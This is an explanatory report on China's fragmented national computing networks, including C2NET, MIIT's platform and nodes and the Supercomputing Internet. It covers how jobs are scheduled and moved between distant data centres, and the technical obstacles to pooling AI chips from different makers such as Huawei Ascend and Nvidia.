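East Data, West Computing determines where computing capacity is built, and C2NET is an attempt to let people share it. A company can take part in the first without sharing anything, by building a data centre in Inner Mongolia, connecting it to its own offices and filling it with its own work. This moves computing to the west, as the government wants, but outside users can't use the machines.

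East Data, West Computing makes sharing more necessary. A data centre in Shenzhen can find other customers in the city if its main tenant leaves, but one in Qingyang has to bring in most of its work from elsewhere. Most earlier facilities were built region by region, with scattered resources and different standards, and Science and Technology Daily calls the result "computing silos". The programme concentrates new data centres in eight hubs, but neighbouring centres in the same hub can still use different chips, software and accounts.

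C2NET is one of several attempts to join these silos, and some of its official peers think it adds to the fragmentation. CAICT, MIIT's research academy, lists the telecom companies' systems, local platforms, C2NET and the Supercomputing Internet as separate efforts in the preface to its *算力互联网体系架构研究报告(2025年)* (2026). It says that together they have produced "strips" of connected computing within industries and "blocks" within regions, and it proposes a "computing internet" to connect them all. CAICT works for a ministry with its own plan, so it has an interest in describing the others as fragments, but its description matches the evidence about who can use which computing resources.

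MIIT's interconnection plan treats C2NET in the same way, listing it with the Supercomputing Internet and city and company platforms as systems to upgrade to common standards. The plan also cites the December 2023 opinions as its basis, so MIIT and the National Data Administration are carrying out the same policy through different platforms.

### The parallel systems

Of the state computing networks, the National Data Administration's monitoring and scheduling system is the closest to Peng Cheng Laboratory, which houses the test version. The system corresponds to the platform in the Five-Year Plan, and the NDRC backs it. The NDRC and the Administration also lead the work on the hubs and guide where new capacity is located, so they can use the system to see whether anyone is using that capacity. The system's published figures are about capacity, and the August announcement, as reported by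 the business news outlet Yicai, gave no number of jobs.

MIIT has built the China Computing Power Platform, which gathers data through provincial platforms and runs an online marketplace. The first ten regions connected in August 2025, including Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, where demand is high, and Ningxia, Qinghai and Xinjiang, which have spare energy. Zhu reported at the time that the operators hoped to connect all 31 regions by 2028, and they had done so by September 2026. The number of registered companies grew from just over 1,000 to more than 10,000 in about a year. These figures show interest, but registering is easy, and a registered company may never have bought any computing time.

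MIIT is also setting up a national interconnection "node", with further nodes for regions and industries. Under its scheme, a supplier registers with its regional node and receives a unique identifier for its computing resources. The identifier records details such as owner, location, type and size, so that every platform can refer to the resources in the same way. Companies that want to resell or dispatch computing must also register. Customers submit their requirements to the node's service centre, which searches for suitable capacity and a network route to it.

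Under the scheme, local authorities get companies to build the service centre and the systems for gathering and choosing resources. The telecom regulator builds the identifier register and the monitoring system itself, because they serve its supervisory role. An industry node has to connect to a regional node and accept supervision from the local authorities. The scheme would give MIIT much of what a national network needs, including a common name for each resource and a record of transactions. However, the government had approved only 17 regional nodes by September 2026, and approved nodes are not necessarily operating.

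It is less clear how the nodes relate to the China Computing Power Platform. Both belong to MIIT, collect information about capacity and help buyers find sellers. Zhong Zhihong, the ministry's chief engineer, described improving the platform and extending the nodes as two tasks. The platform has 31 provincial branches and the node system has 17 regional ones, so they can't be two names for one organisation, though some regions may run them together.

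The National Supercomputing Internet began with scientific users. The Ministry of Science and Technology guided its construction, and its core node is in Zhengzhou, Henan. Ma (2026), in *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips*, reported in April that Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, had started a cluster of 60,000 AI processors there for scientific research. The wider network is open to universities, research institutes and small companies.

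Of all these systems, the Supercomputing Internet publishes the most about its use. An earlier profile on China Daily's regional site claimed that it had more than 120,000 users and connected over 20 centres in 14 provinces, with prices 20% to 30% below comparable commercial services. The network's customers include a small weather-forecasting company in Beijing. Huanqiu describes a laboratory in Zhengzhou that uses the network to design antibody drugs, and says it can cut a month of computing to a week. The work involves both physical simulation and AI models with tens of billions of parameters. Such a project suits a network with different kinds of machines because the user can send the simulation to a supercomputer and the AI work to AI chips, without needing distant chips to share one calculation.

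The telecom companies have an advantage over all the government platforms because they own both data centres and the cables between them. China Mobile can move a customer's job from Wuhan to one of its own data centres in Qingyang without negotiating with another operator. Its Hubei subsidiary also wants to manage other people's idle machines and sell start-ups access to them. The telecom companies are probably better placed than anyone to dispatch ordinary commercial jobs over long distances today. However, MIIT's plan asks them to improve the links between their private computing networks and the speed of transmission across them, which suggests that these are still a weak point.

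The table compares the systems. The scales measure different things, and the same machine can appear in several rows, so the figures cannot be added up.

| System | Sponsor | Main function | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2NET | Peng Cheng Laboratory | Sending work among member centres | Nine cities at launch in 2022; no recent total |
| Monitoring and scheduling system | National Data Administration, with the NDRC | Monitoring national capacity; testing scheduling | 1.45 million PFLOPS monitored (Yicai) |
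| China Computing Power Platform | MIIT | Monitoring; online marketplace | All 31 provincial-level regions; over 2,000 products on sale (China Daily) |
| Interconnection nodes | MIIT and local authorities | Identifying resources; matching buyers and sellers | 17 regional nodes approved (经济参考报) |
| National Supercomputing Internet | Ministry of Science and Technology (guidance) | Selling access to supercomputing and AI chips | Over 3 million processor cores and 200,000 GPUs (Ma) |
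| Telecom platforms | State-owned telecom companies | Dispatching jobs over the companies' own networks | In Hubei, 27 city data centres and 42 computing nodes, some unfinished (People's Daily) |

### Connections, duplication and authority

Some of these systems have begun to connect. Cao Zhiguang, a vice president of Sugon's Henan subsidiary, told Guiyang Daily in July 2026 that the Zhengzhou node had joined the national computing network's scheduling system, so that different kinds of machines in different regions could be used together. He did not say how many jobs the node had received through the system. Sugon supplies the machines, so it has a reason to present them as well connected, but the claim is plausible because a large public centre would be an obvious early member. Chongqing's plan also supports links between the western region's scheduling platform and others in China.

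The clearest duplication is between MIIT and the National Data Administration, which both monitor computing across the country and intend to improve scheduling. Their claims of coverage are hard to compare. MIIT announced "integrated" national monitoring once every provincial platform had connected, but it could still miss many data centres if they don't report to those platforms. The Administration gives the amount of computing it monitors, which is about 60% or 66% of the national total, depending on the total used. It covers fewer places than MIIT but may have better data on the biggest ones.

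A data centre operator in Gansu could have to report to the Administration's system because the centre is in a hub, to the provincial platform because MIIT collects data there, and to a regional node if it wants an identifier. It might also list its machines on the Supercomputing Internet. Each connection takes staff time and possibly different software. Common standards would reduce this work, but the Administration has its own technical committee, TC609, while MIIT is writing separate standards for identifiers, interfaces and trading. The two sets may be compatible, and if they are not, engineers could write software to translate between them.

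Duplication among marketplaces does less harm. A computing centre can offer its chips on several platforms, just as a hotel can list its rooms on several booking sites, and having several platforms may even keep fees down. But the platforms need to agree on a way to share sales data quickly, so that two of them don't sell the same idle machines for the same night. A daily report of capacity is far too slow for this.

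The top-level division of authority is clear, but nobody has settled whose instruction counts when a customer applies through one platform for machines that belong to another. The NDRC coordinates the network and guides investment, and the National Data Administration is in charge of monitoring and scheduling. MIIT regulates the telecom companies and runs its own interconnection programme, while the Ministry of Science and Technology has guided supercomputing. In September the State Council, China's cabinet, called for stronger monitoring and scheduling and for companies to help bring resources together. That call does not favour either ministry's platform.

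Fang Lei, chairman of 九章云极, argued to China Securities Journal that customers should combine computing from different providers themselves. A company training its own model could buy some computing from his firm and some from a rival, then use a fast private network to work with both. The customer would write its own system for dividing the work, since it cares most about the cost. The state would provide the network and let companies decide how to use it. This fits the NDRC's statement about markets better than a single national scheduler would, and it would avoid the question of which ministry is in charge. It would work best for large companies with good engineers. A hospital or a small manufacturer would still need someone to choose a centre for it, and Fang's company is among those that want to provide that service.

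## How does a job get from a user to a distant centre?

C2NET's software already chooses a centre for some users, who reach it through OpenI, the open-source AI community at Peng Cheng Laboratory. OpenI lets users run jobs either on its own cluster or on C2NET. A user who picks C2NET specifies a type of chip, and the system assigns the job to a member centre.

OpenI's documents are better evidence that C2NET can dispatch jobs than the news reports of its 2022 launch. One user's complaint on OpenI includes a failed job's number, which dates the job to September 2023, so people were sending work to the network by then. The documents don't show how many jobs C2NET handles. Each of their examples uses a single chip, so they are not evidence of pooling.

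### Registering a centre and reporting its load

Hong, Yu Yue, Gao Wen and others describe a general design for such a system. A government or a group of companies runs a few "master nodes". Each computing centre connects to them as a "worker node" and catalogues its resources. The master nodes combine these catalogues with users' job descriptions and send instructions to the centres.

The interface manual for Xiamen's city platform, which is separate from C2NET, gives a real example of a catalogue. Every pool of machines, every server and every AI card has its own ID. A server's entry lists its pool, processors and memory, and a card's entry lists its server, maker, model and rated speed.

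The catalogue has enough information to find a Huawei card of a particular model, but not to choose a centre for a large job. The card's entry gives a rated speed but not the arithmetic precision it applies to, and if the rating is a range, the operator reports the top of it. The catalogue also has no field for the speed of the centre's external network link, which can matter more than its chips when the dataset is large.

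Operators in Xiamen report their load once a day. For each customer, they send 24 hourly readings of how busy the chips, processors, memory, storage and network were. They also send a "usage rate", listed as real-time status, but the manual defines this as the share of capacity that customers have rented. If customers have rented 50 of a pool's 100 PFLOPS, its usage rate is 50%, even if their programs are idle. The hourly readings are useful for planning but arrive too late to help a scheduler find a free chip.

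Hong and colleagues treat keeping this information current as a separate design problem. The platform needs rules for what to update, how often and by what method. A card's model changes only when someone replaces the card, while the queue for it can change every minute, so reporting both on the same schedule makes little sense.

### What the user asks for

OpenI's job template for C2NET has fields for the type and number of cards, processor cores and memory. The user also selects a dataset, a program to run and a software image, which is a packaged copy of the environment the program needs. The user can also select an already trained model. The sample training jobs each use one card, with 24 processor cores for Huawei's Ascend 910 and eight for Nvidia's V100.

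The template covers six families of chips, including products from Huawei, Nvidia, Cambricon, Enflame and Iluvatar, so C2NET is no longer limited to the Ascend chips it launched with. Each family needs its own software image. OpenI's sample project, which recognises handwritten digits, has a separate folder of code for each of four families. Because programs don't move freely between chips from different makers, users need to know what kind of chip they are using, though not where it is.

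The template has no field for a deadline or a budget, though both would help a scheduler. *Survey on Wise Scheduling in Computing Power Network* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats them as standard inputs. Without a deadline, the software can't distinguish a job needed by morning from one that can wait until the weekend. Users can usually supply these limits, but they are less likely to know how long a job will take, so a scheduler may have to predict this from records of similar jobs.

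### Choosing a centre

The scheduler first rules out the centres that can't do the job. A centre must have the right type of chip and enough memory, and the owner of the data must be willing and legally able to send it there. For example, a hospital whose patient records have to stay in the city can't send them to a centre elsewhere, even if that centre is cheap and idle.

The scheduler can then give each remaining centre *i* a score and choose the lowest:

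Score*ᵢ* = *a* × (*D*/*Bᵢ* + *Qᵢ* + *Rᵢ*) + *b* × *Cᵢ*

Here *D* is the amount of data to move and *Bᵢ* is the speed of the link, so *D*/*Bᵢ* is the transfer time. *Qᵢ* is how long the job waits for chips after its data arrives, *Rᵢ* is how long it runs, and *Cᵢ* is the total price. The weights *a* and *b* set the importance of time and money. If *b* is 1 and the price is in yuan, *a* is the amount the user would pay to finish an hour sooner. A deadline limits the sum in brackets, and a budget limits *Cᵢ*.

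This is a simple case of the problem that Li and colleagues describe, in which a scheduler may also have to consider energy use, idle machines or user satisfaction. *Reinforcement Learning in Computing and Network Convergence Orchestration* (2022) mentions an earlier scheme that gave weights to delay, energy and payment. Another method is to show the user every option that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. The user then chooses, which avoids putting a price on an hour but takes more effort.

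It is not clear what formula C2NET uses. China Telecom's commercial scheduling product lets customers choose between policies that include best performance, lowest cost, low carbon and best overall, according to the company's cloud site, ctyun. The first two in effect put nearly all the weight on time and on money, respectively.

A computer can place one job in a moment by calculating the score for every centre, but placing many jobs is much harder because each one lengthens the queue for the others. There are 10^20 ways to assign 20 jobs to ten centres, even before choosing the order in which each centre runs them. Li and colleagues note that the matching problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer in a reasonable time as the problem grows.

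Schedulers therefore settle for a good plan. They can apply a simple rule, such as running the shortest job first or the one with the earliest deadline, which is quick but may give a poor result. They can also start with a rough plan and improve it until time runs out. A longer search usually gives a better plan, and an extra minute of searching matters little to a user whose job will run for a week.

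### When moving the data is worthwhile

Suppose a user has a dataset of 72 terabytes, which is 576 trillion bits. Moving it takes 16 hours at 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) and 1.6 hours at 100 Gbit/s. The chips at the local centre will be free in 10 hours. A distant centre has the same chips idle, so the job would run equally fast in either place.

| Option | Transfer | Queue | Job starts after |
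|---|---|---|---|
| Local centre | None | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Distant centre, 10 Gbit/s | 16 hours | None | 16 hours |
| Distant centre, 100 Gbit/s | 1.6 hours | None | 1.6 hours |

Sending the job to the distant centre lets it start 8.4 hours sooner over the faster link, but six hours later over the slower one, even though the distant chips are free the whole time. At 16 Gbit/s, the transfer takes exactly 10 hours and the job would start at the same time at either centre.

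If the distant centre is 3,000 yuan cheaper, it is the better choice, even on the slower link, for users who value an hour's delay at less than 500 yuan. Western data centres with cheap power might attract these users.

Transfer time depends on the size of the dataset as much as the speed of the link. A 1-terabyte dataset takes about 13 minutes to move at 10 Gbit/s, so a user with a small dataset and a long local queue is nearly always better off sending the job away. No transfer is needed if the distant centre already has a copy of the data, and a user running 50 experiments on the same dataset needs to send it only once. Li and colleagues similarly argue that, under East Data, West Computing, whether to send data west depends on the combined cost of computing and communication, and that some of it should stay in the east.

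### The CENI transfer test

Researchers have shown that the faster transfer in this example is possible. They sent 72 terabytes of data from FAST, a giant radio telescope, about 1,000 kilometres from Guizhou to Hubei in 1.6 hours, using the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI), a state-backed experimental network. The network spans more than 40 cities and has more than 55,000 kilometres of optical fibre, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's new nation-spanning network eclipses 100 Gbps transferring 72 terabytes across 1,000km*.

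The telescope, for example, needs such a link because it produces around 100 terabytes of data a day. Sending that data would take more than 22 hours at 10 Gbit/s, but only a little over two hours at 100 Gbit/s.

Chinese media claimed that the test transfer would have taken nearly two years over ordinary networks. That implies a speed of about 9 Mbit/s, which is slow even for a home connection. An ordinary 1 Gbit/s line would take just under a week, so the claim exaggerates CENI's advantage. CENI was still about 100 times as fast as that line, which is impressive.

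But the test was a demonstration on a network its operators controlled, and the speed would be hard to repeat for many customers at once. Each of CENI's optical channels carries 100 Gbit/s, so this one transfer used nearly a whole channel. If ten customers shared the channel equally, each would get 10 Gbit/s, and moving 72 terabytes would take 16 hours again.

The equipment at both ends must also handle the link's speed. At 100 Gbit/s, the sending centre must read 12.5 gigabytes from storage every second, and the receiving centre must write them just as fast. Slow disks or an old switch inside the building can delay loading a dataset even when a centre has a fast connection to the national network. The test doesn't show how typical C2NET centres perform or what a customer would pay for such a link.

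CENI's designers also want to guarantee both the delivery of data over long distances and how long it takes, which is called deterministic networking. This could be as useful to a scheduler as high speed. If a link reliably carries 40 Gbit/s, the scheduler can calculate when the data will arrive. If the speed varies between 5 and 100 Gbit/s, it may drop after the transfer has started, making the chosen centre a bad choice.

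### Two schedulers and old information

C2NET's central software assigns each job to a centre, but the centre's own scheduler determines when the job gets its chips. OpenI offers software called Octopus for this lower level, which runs jobs in containers at a single site and tracks machine time. Centres that already have their own systems are unlikely to replace them just to join a network.

The central software therefore has to work with many kinds of local scheduler. PCM, a program whose code is on OpenI, coordinates clouds and has separate components for containers, virtual machines and Slurm, a queueing system common on supercomputers. This is sensible, but someone has to maintain each component as the local systems change.

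The central scheduler's estimate of the queue can be wrong by the time the data arrives. In the example above, suppose the distant centre was idle when it last reported its load, but one of its own customers starts a 12-hour job on the chips just as the transfer begins. The data arrives after 1.6 hours, and the user's job then waits another 10.4 hours. The job starts two hours later than it would have at the home centre.

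The central scheduler could avoid this by reserving the chips before it moves the data. The owner would then have to leave them idle during the transfer, or run short jobs that it can stop at any time. Leaving them idle for 1.6 hours may be acceptable, but 16 hours would be expensive.

Reservations also require a centre's owner to give up some control. Hong and colleagues want rules for how centres behave that still leave owners in control of their machines. These aims conflict when an owner's best customer wants chips that a stranger has reserved through the network, because the owner has good reason to favour the customer it knows.

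Ordinary network routing cannot be used unchanged to send jobs to distant centres. Hong and colleagues point out that it is designed to maximise the traffic at each moment and does not account for how long a job will occupy the machines at the other end. A router can send the next packet another way if a link becomes busy, but a scheduler that reassigns a 72-terabyte job has to move the data again.

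Li and colleagues describe two ways to revise a plan after something goes wrong. A scheduler can review the plan at fixed intervals, or respond whenever a machine fails or a job overruns. Responding to every change can lead to constant adjustments. For jobs with large datasets, the scheduler should probably reorder jobs within each centre often and move them between centres only when the gain is large.

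Hong and colleagues trained an AI system to manage resources using reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own decisions. They tested it with business data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and report that it used resources efficiently and rarely broke its service commitments. However, the testbed ran event-driven functions, which are very different from long training jobs with huge datasets, so the result is only weak evidence of how the system would perform on a national network.

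Li and colleagues are more sceptical of AI for this purpose. Most deep learning needs examples with correct answers, which here would be the best schedules, and nobody can calculate those quickly for large problems. They accept that reinforcement learning, which doesn't need such examples, may suit real-time scheduling, but they consider the field immature.

### Loading the data, running the job and returning the results

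According to an OpenI developers' note, C2NET first assigns the job to a centre, then moves the dataset and any model files there. If the move fails, the job stops before it runs. This happened to the user in September 2023, who received only the name of the function that had failed. The developers added a field for error messages so that users could see the cause in the log.

The software image also has to reach the centre. For three of the six chip families, the template points to images on Huawei's cloud service. The centre can keep a copy of a popular image to avoid downloading it for each job, but it may have to fetch a user's customised image from elsewhere.

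A small software library called c2net connects the user's program to its files. At the start, the program calls a function that loads the data and model into the container and gives their locations. At the end, it calls another function that sends the results back to OpenI. Users can download results this way from training jobs, but not yet from debugging sessions.

Two centres may organise their storage differently, so without the library a user would have to edit the program for each centre or find out in advance where the job was going. OpenI uses the same library for its own cluster, so a user can test a program there before sending it to C2NET.

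OpenI charges for computing in points per card-hour. One user complained on OpenI that GPU jobs on C2NET used up points too fast, and proposed rates of 1 point an hour for Nvidia's T4, 3 for the V100 and 5 for the A100. The staff replied that they would not change the system soon and suggested earning more points through community activities. Points are a reasonable way to ration a research service, but they don't show that C2NET can handle commercial payments between owners.

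C2NET's developers have planned for users beyond OpenI's. OpenI's *application api doc* describes separate C2NET services for datasets, jobs, models and orders, and an adapter that connects them to OpenI. OpenI is therefore one way to access the network, and the developers could add others without rebuilding the rest.

In Xiamen, operators report contracts instead of individual jobs. Each report gives the customer, the amount and the start and end dates, and the operator can attach the contract. The manual for this "scheduling service platform" covers only load figures and contracts. It has no command for sending a job to a centre, so a centre could follow the manual fully and be monitored without the platform being able to send it jobs.

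### Common names and interfaces

International standards for computing networks began with the overall design. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, issued a framework in 2021. The survey *Computing Power Network* lists it as Y.2501. A later ITU standard united several competing terms for the idea under one name. This was useful because researchers were using at least five English names for it, according to Li and colleagues.

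A framework like this describes the parts of a network and what each should do. Engineers connecting two centres need much more detail, down to the name and unit of every field in a message. The Xiamen manual provides this for load reports, but one of its examples uses two indicator codes that don't appear in its own list. An operator that copied the example could send data that the platform doesn't recognise.

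To dispatch jobs across the country, platforms would need standard messages for submitting a job, checking its progress, cancelling it and recording the chip time it used. They would also need to define terms the same way. If "usage" means rented capacity in one city and busy chips in another, a scheduler that combines the figures will make bad choices even when every message is correctly formatted.

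If the same card has a different ID on each of three platforms, a scheduler that uses all three could count it as three cards. MIIT's national identifiers could prevent this double counting, but only if the platforms adopt them.

*面向算力互联网的算力标识符体系设计* (刘, 张 and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing identifier systems do not describe and locate computing resources or keep up with real-time changes well enough, and proposes a new system for the "computing internet". It would be best to keep the identifier fixed and have it point to a separate record of the current load, because an ID that changed with the queue would be useless for contracts and bills.

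### Security between owners

Xiamen's platform has sensible protections for the reports that operators send. It gives each operator an ID and secret keys. The operator encrypts its data and signs each message, so the platform can check who sent it and whether anyone has altered it. Each message also has a time stamp and a random code. The manual suggests having messages expire after five minutes, which makes it harder for an attacker to record one and resend it later.

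These measures protect the information from outsiders, but operators also have to trust the platform itself. A daily report names an operator's customers and gives their industries, how much computing each one rents and how busy its machines were each hour. A competitor could use this to find customers who are about to need more capacity or are paying for chips they barely use.

The centre that runs a job also takes a risk, because the program comes from someone it doesn't know. Containers partly isolate programs. Since January 2024, OpenI's user agreement has also banned "intranet penetration" tools, which can open a path from the internet into a private network. On C2NET, that network might belong to another organisation. The ban won't stop a determined attacker, so each centre still has to monitor the traffic that jobs send out.

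Hong and colleagues propose using a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can secretly change, to help the owners enforce common rules. It could help settle disputes over who agreed to what, but it can't verify that the original entries were true. If a centre reports that it ran a job on eight cards when it used only four, the blockchain will preserve the false report. To detect this, the customer would need independent evidence, such as measurements from inside the job or a test program with a known running time.

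## Why is it hard to pool chips from different makers?

Each job on C2NET uses a single family of chips. Moving a whole job to a different kind of chip is difficult, but a scheduler must be able to do it to send work wherever machines are free. Pooling, which means running one job on several kinds of chip at once, is harder still because the chips have to keep pace with one another as well as run the program correctly.

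### Moving a whole job to a different chip

Developers usually describe an AI model in a framework such as PyTorch. The framework breaks the model into operators, basic steps such as multiplying two matrices. Each operator needs a kernel, a small program that carries it out on a particular chip. A compiler can merge operators so the chip does less work, and a runtime and driver pass the work to the hardware. Nvidia's software for its chips is CUDA, and Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips is CANN. The table matches their main parts, mostly following *MindVL* (2025), a paper on training a model for images and text on Ascend chips.

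| Layer | Nvidia | Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch with an adapter, torch_npu |
| Compiler | PyTorch's own, torch.compile | CANN's graph compiler |
| Library of ready-made operators | cuDNN | aclNN |
| Language for new kernels | CUDA C | Ascend C |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Runtime and driver | Nvidia's | Huawei's |

Some of the work is routine because Huawei's stack is similar enough to Nvidia's. According to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend, the adapter maps PyTorch's operators to CANN kernels. A developer who uses only common operators may have little to change. But the study found that the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, had only some of the CUDA version's features, and which features it had varied by release. Two Ascend centres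 with different software versions may therefore be unable to run the same job.

Unusual operators need rewriting to run on another maker's chips. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes the Ascend software for a model that understands and generates images. The developers redirected calls to Nvidia's runtime, so they could leave those calls in the model's files. However, they had to rebuild the code for "mixture of experts", a design in which each piece of data uses only part of the model, because the GPU version relied on a kernel written in the Triton language.

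Writing such kernels is specialist work. The programmer has to control how data moves through the chip's memory, cut matrices into suitable tiles and coordinate separate units for matrix and vector arithmetic (*CANN Bench*, 2026). New models bring new operators and number formats faster than people can write kernels by hand. AI can help, but language models have had far more CUDA code to learn from, according to *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which covers training DeepSeek-V4 models with Ascend 910C chips.

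A program that gives correct results on a new chip can still be very slow. In *TrainBridge*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved a small language-model training job from eight Nvidia H100s to eight Ascend 910Cs. The 910C has about 76% of the H100's rated 16-bit speed, so the job should have taken about 1.3 times as long. It took 563 seconds instead of 128, or 4.4 times as long.

Most of the gap comes from the compiler. The Ascend compiler could not produce a working version of the whole program. Without compilation, the H100s took 338 seconds, and the Ascend chips took only 1.7 times as long. One step, which shifts some of the model's data by one position, took 2.6 milliseconds on Ascend at first and 0.5 milliseconds after a rewrite.

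TrainBridge gives an AI coding agent the changes Nvidia's compiler made, so the agent can look for similar improvements on Ascend. In three 12-hour trials, an ordinary agent cut the job's running time to 419 seconds on average, and TrainBridge cut it to 283. Over 27 versions of the program, TrainBridge reduced the average Ascend time from 4.0 to 2.0 times the GPU time. On four other training jobs, the average fell from 2.8 to 1.5 times the GPU time.

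These are large gains for little human effort, but the agent had 8 to 18 hours to tune each program. Tuning for that long is worthwhile for a training run that lasts weeks, but not for a ten-minute job. A scheduler that uses rated speeds to predict how long an untuned program will take could be wrong by a factor of three.

Developers also have to check that the model still learns properly. Different chips may add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so the same matrix multiplication can give slightly different results. Chen and colleagues accepted a version of their main program only if it reached the required accuracy at the same training step as the original.

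*H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a project at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested four unnamed AI chips by training a 20-billion-parameter model on each. It compared the training loss on each chip, a measure of the model's errors, with the loss on Nvidia's A100. Over 300 steps, the average differences ranged from 0.4% to 1.2%, within the project's limit of 1.5%. These results are encouraging, but small differences have more time to build up in a full training run, which is far longer.

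### ERNIE 3.0 Titan on two kinds of chip

Peng Cheng Laboratory and Baidu faced these problems in 2021, when they trained a Chinese language model with 260 billion parameters. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that they used Ascend 910 chips at the laboratory and Nvidia V100 GPUs at Baidu.

The Ascend chips were fast at 16-bit arithmetic but slow with small matrices and with matrices whose size changed during training, both of which are common in language processing. Launching kernels for small layers also took longer on Ascend than on GPUs. This mattered because some layers at the end of the model were only 768 units wide, compared with 12,288 in the main part.

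Engineers often train a large model as a pipeline, dividing its layers into stages that run on different groups of chips and passing data from one stage to the next. A division that suited GPUs worked badly on Ascend chips because the small layers took too long. The engineers therefore changed how they divided the layers and replaced variable sizes with fixed ones. With the new division, 480 Ascend chips had 2.19 times the throughput of 392 chips with the old one, or about 1.8 times as much per chip.

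The project also reported 91.7% weak scaling on 1,920 chips, meaning the system kept 91.7% of its speed per chip when chips and work increased in the same proportion. If the comparison was with the 480-chip run, four times as many chips did about 3.7 times as much work per second.

*End-to-end Adaptive Distributed Training on PaddlePaddle* (Ao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the 91.7% efficiency figure for the laboratory's Ascend chips alone. Sun and colleagues write that they trained the model on "both" clusters, but neither account reports a run that used the two at once. The project is therefore good evidence that engineers could move a very large model between different makers' chips, but it provides no evidence of pooling. A later system, Nebula-I, did mix GPUs and Ascend chips over a long-distance link.

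### Waiting for the slowest chips

In a typical large training run, the chips work through a batch of examples together. They calculate a gradient, a set of corrections to the model's parameters, and combine their results before starting the next batch. *Training DNN Models over Heterogeneous Clusters with Optimal Performance* (Nie, Maghakian and Liu, 2023) describes how, on mixed hardware, the fast machines wait for the slowest at every step.

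Suppose one group of chips can process three examples a second and another can process one. They share a batch of four.

| Examples for fast and slow group | Fast group's time | Slow group's time | Combined speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.67 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 a second |
| 3 and 1 | 1 second | 1 second | 4 a second |

With an equal split, the two groups together are slower than the fast group alone. In general, if group *i* has speed *vᵢ* and receives *wᵢ* examples, the combined speed is the total number of examples divided by the largest *wᵢ*/*vᵢ*. It is highest when each group's share is proportional to its speed.

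This leaves out the time the groups need to exchange results. If the exchange adds a third of a second to each step, even the best split gives only three examples a second, and including the slow group doesn't increase the speed.

Engineers also need to know each chip's real speed, which can be very different from its rated speed. Tang and colleagues trained a 100-billion-parameter model on each of their four types of chip separately. The chip with the highest rating, more than 1.5 times that of an A100, processed 99.5 tokens (pieces of text) a second. Two chips with lower ratings than the A100 processed 137 and 144. The top-rated chip had only 32 gigabytes of memory, so the engineers had to offload some work to ordinary processors and split each layer across eight chips, which slowed training.

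### Mismatched memory and number formats

Limited memory can also rule out dividing a model according to the chips' speeds. In *MemX*, Meng, Sun and Zhu (2026) tried to split a 32-layer language model between two makers' chips. One was rated at about 300 TFLOPS and had 32 gigabytes of memory, and the other was rated at about 256 TFLOPS and had 64 gigabytes. When they divided the layers by measured speed, the first chip received 21 and ran out of memory. When they divided them by memory, the first chip received only eight and spent more than half its time waiting.

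The loss from waiting is probably nearer 30% than the 65% Meng and colleagues report. Running alone, the first chip achieved 70 TFLOPS and the second 86, or 156 in total, and they compare that total with the 55 achieved in the mixed run. But by their own timings, the second chip was always busy and the first was busy 41% of the time, which should give about 115 TFLOPS in total, or 57 per chip. The 55 is therefore probably an average per chip, which would make the mixed total about 110.

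A chip that is short of memory can discard intermediate results and recalculate them when it needs them. This lets it hold more layers but takes extra time. MemX chooses how much each kind of chip should recalculate, instead of applying one rule to all of them. Its developers tested it on only 20 GPUs and simulated clusters of 40 and 60.

Even chips from one maker can be hard to combine. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ETH*, mixed two versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B that had the same amount of memory, but one was about 1.2 times as fast as the other. With existing methods for dividing layers, the slowest device took up to 1.92 times as long as the fastest, and up to 32% of the computing power was idle. A network of only Ascend centres could have the same problem if the centres bought their chips in different years.

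Part of the difficulty is that a model's layers are large units for dividing work between chips. If each stage has five layers, moving one changes a stage's work by 20%. Yu and colleagues instead set up several pipelines and gave the faster ones more training examples. Since a batch contains far more examples than a model has layers, this divides the work much more finely. Training was up to twice as fast as with earlier systems.

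Number formats can be another obstacle. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) describes Huawei's Ascend 910A, which has the same 256-TFLOPS rating as the chips in Cloud Brain II but no matrix units for 32-bit numbers. Software can approximate one 32-bit multiplication with three 16-bit ones, which cuts the chip's maximum speed to about 85 TFLOPS. Different chips working together have to use a format that they all handle well or convert the numbers passed between them.

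### Getting the chips to communicate

Nvidia's NCCL and other makers' communication libraries use code written for each maker's own hardware. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *HetCCL* that an Nvidia chip and another maker's chip can't use these libraries to combine their gradients. More general software, such as Gloo, gets around this by copying the data from the first chip to an ordinary processor's memory, across the network and then to the second chip. In their tests, copying to and from the processor's memory took more than 3.8 times as long as copying within the chips' own memory.

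HetCCL lets network cards read and write the chips' memory directly. It moved data between different makers' chips more than six times as fast as Gloo. But it added up gradients at no more than 70.8% of the speed of the slower maker's own library.

Software can't make up for a lack of network bandwidth. One maker's server in the tests had a single 100 Gbit/s network card for 16 chips, while another's had eight 400 Gbit/s cards for eight chips, giving it 64 times as much bandwidth per chip.

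Chips may also store the same part of a model differently. In an example from Yu and colleagues, two chips each hold a full set of 30 gradient values, while another two divide the set and hold 15 each. The software must match corresponding values before it can add them. ETH does this by cutting the gradients into matching blocks. Filling the gaps with zeros would also work, but the chips would then send useless data.

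Engineers can avoid much of this by giving each pipeline stage only one kind of chip. Chips of the same kind then combine gradients among themselves, using their maker's library. Different kinds only pass results from one stage to the next. H2 uses this design and puts the chips with the most memory in the early stages, which need the most memory.

### How well mixed clusters work

Tang and colleagues ran the largest Chinese tests with detailed results. They trained a 100-billion-parameter model on equal numbers of each kind of chip and compared the speed with the chips' combined speed in separate runs. They tested two batch sizes: the size used in one separate run, and the sum of the sizes used in all of them.

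| Chips | Kinds of chip | Speed with the same batch | Speed with the larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 3 | 89.6% | 109.0% |
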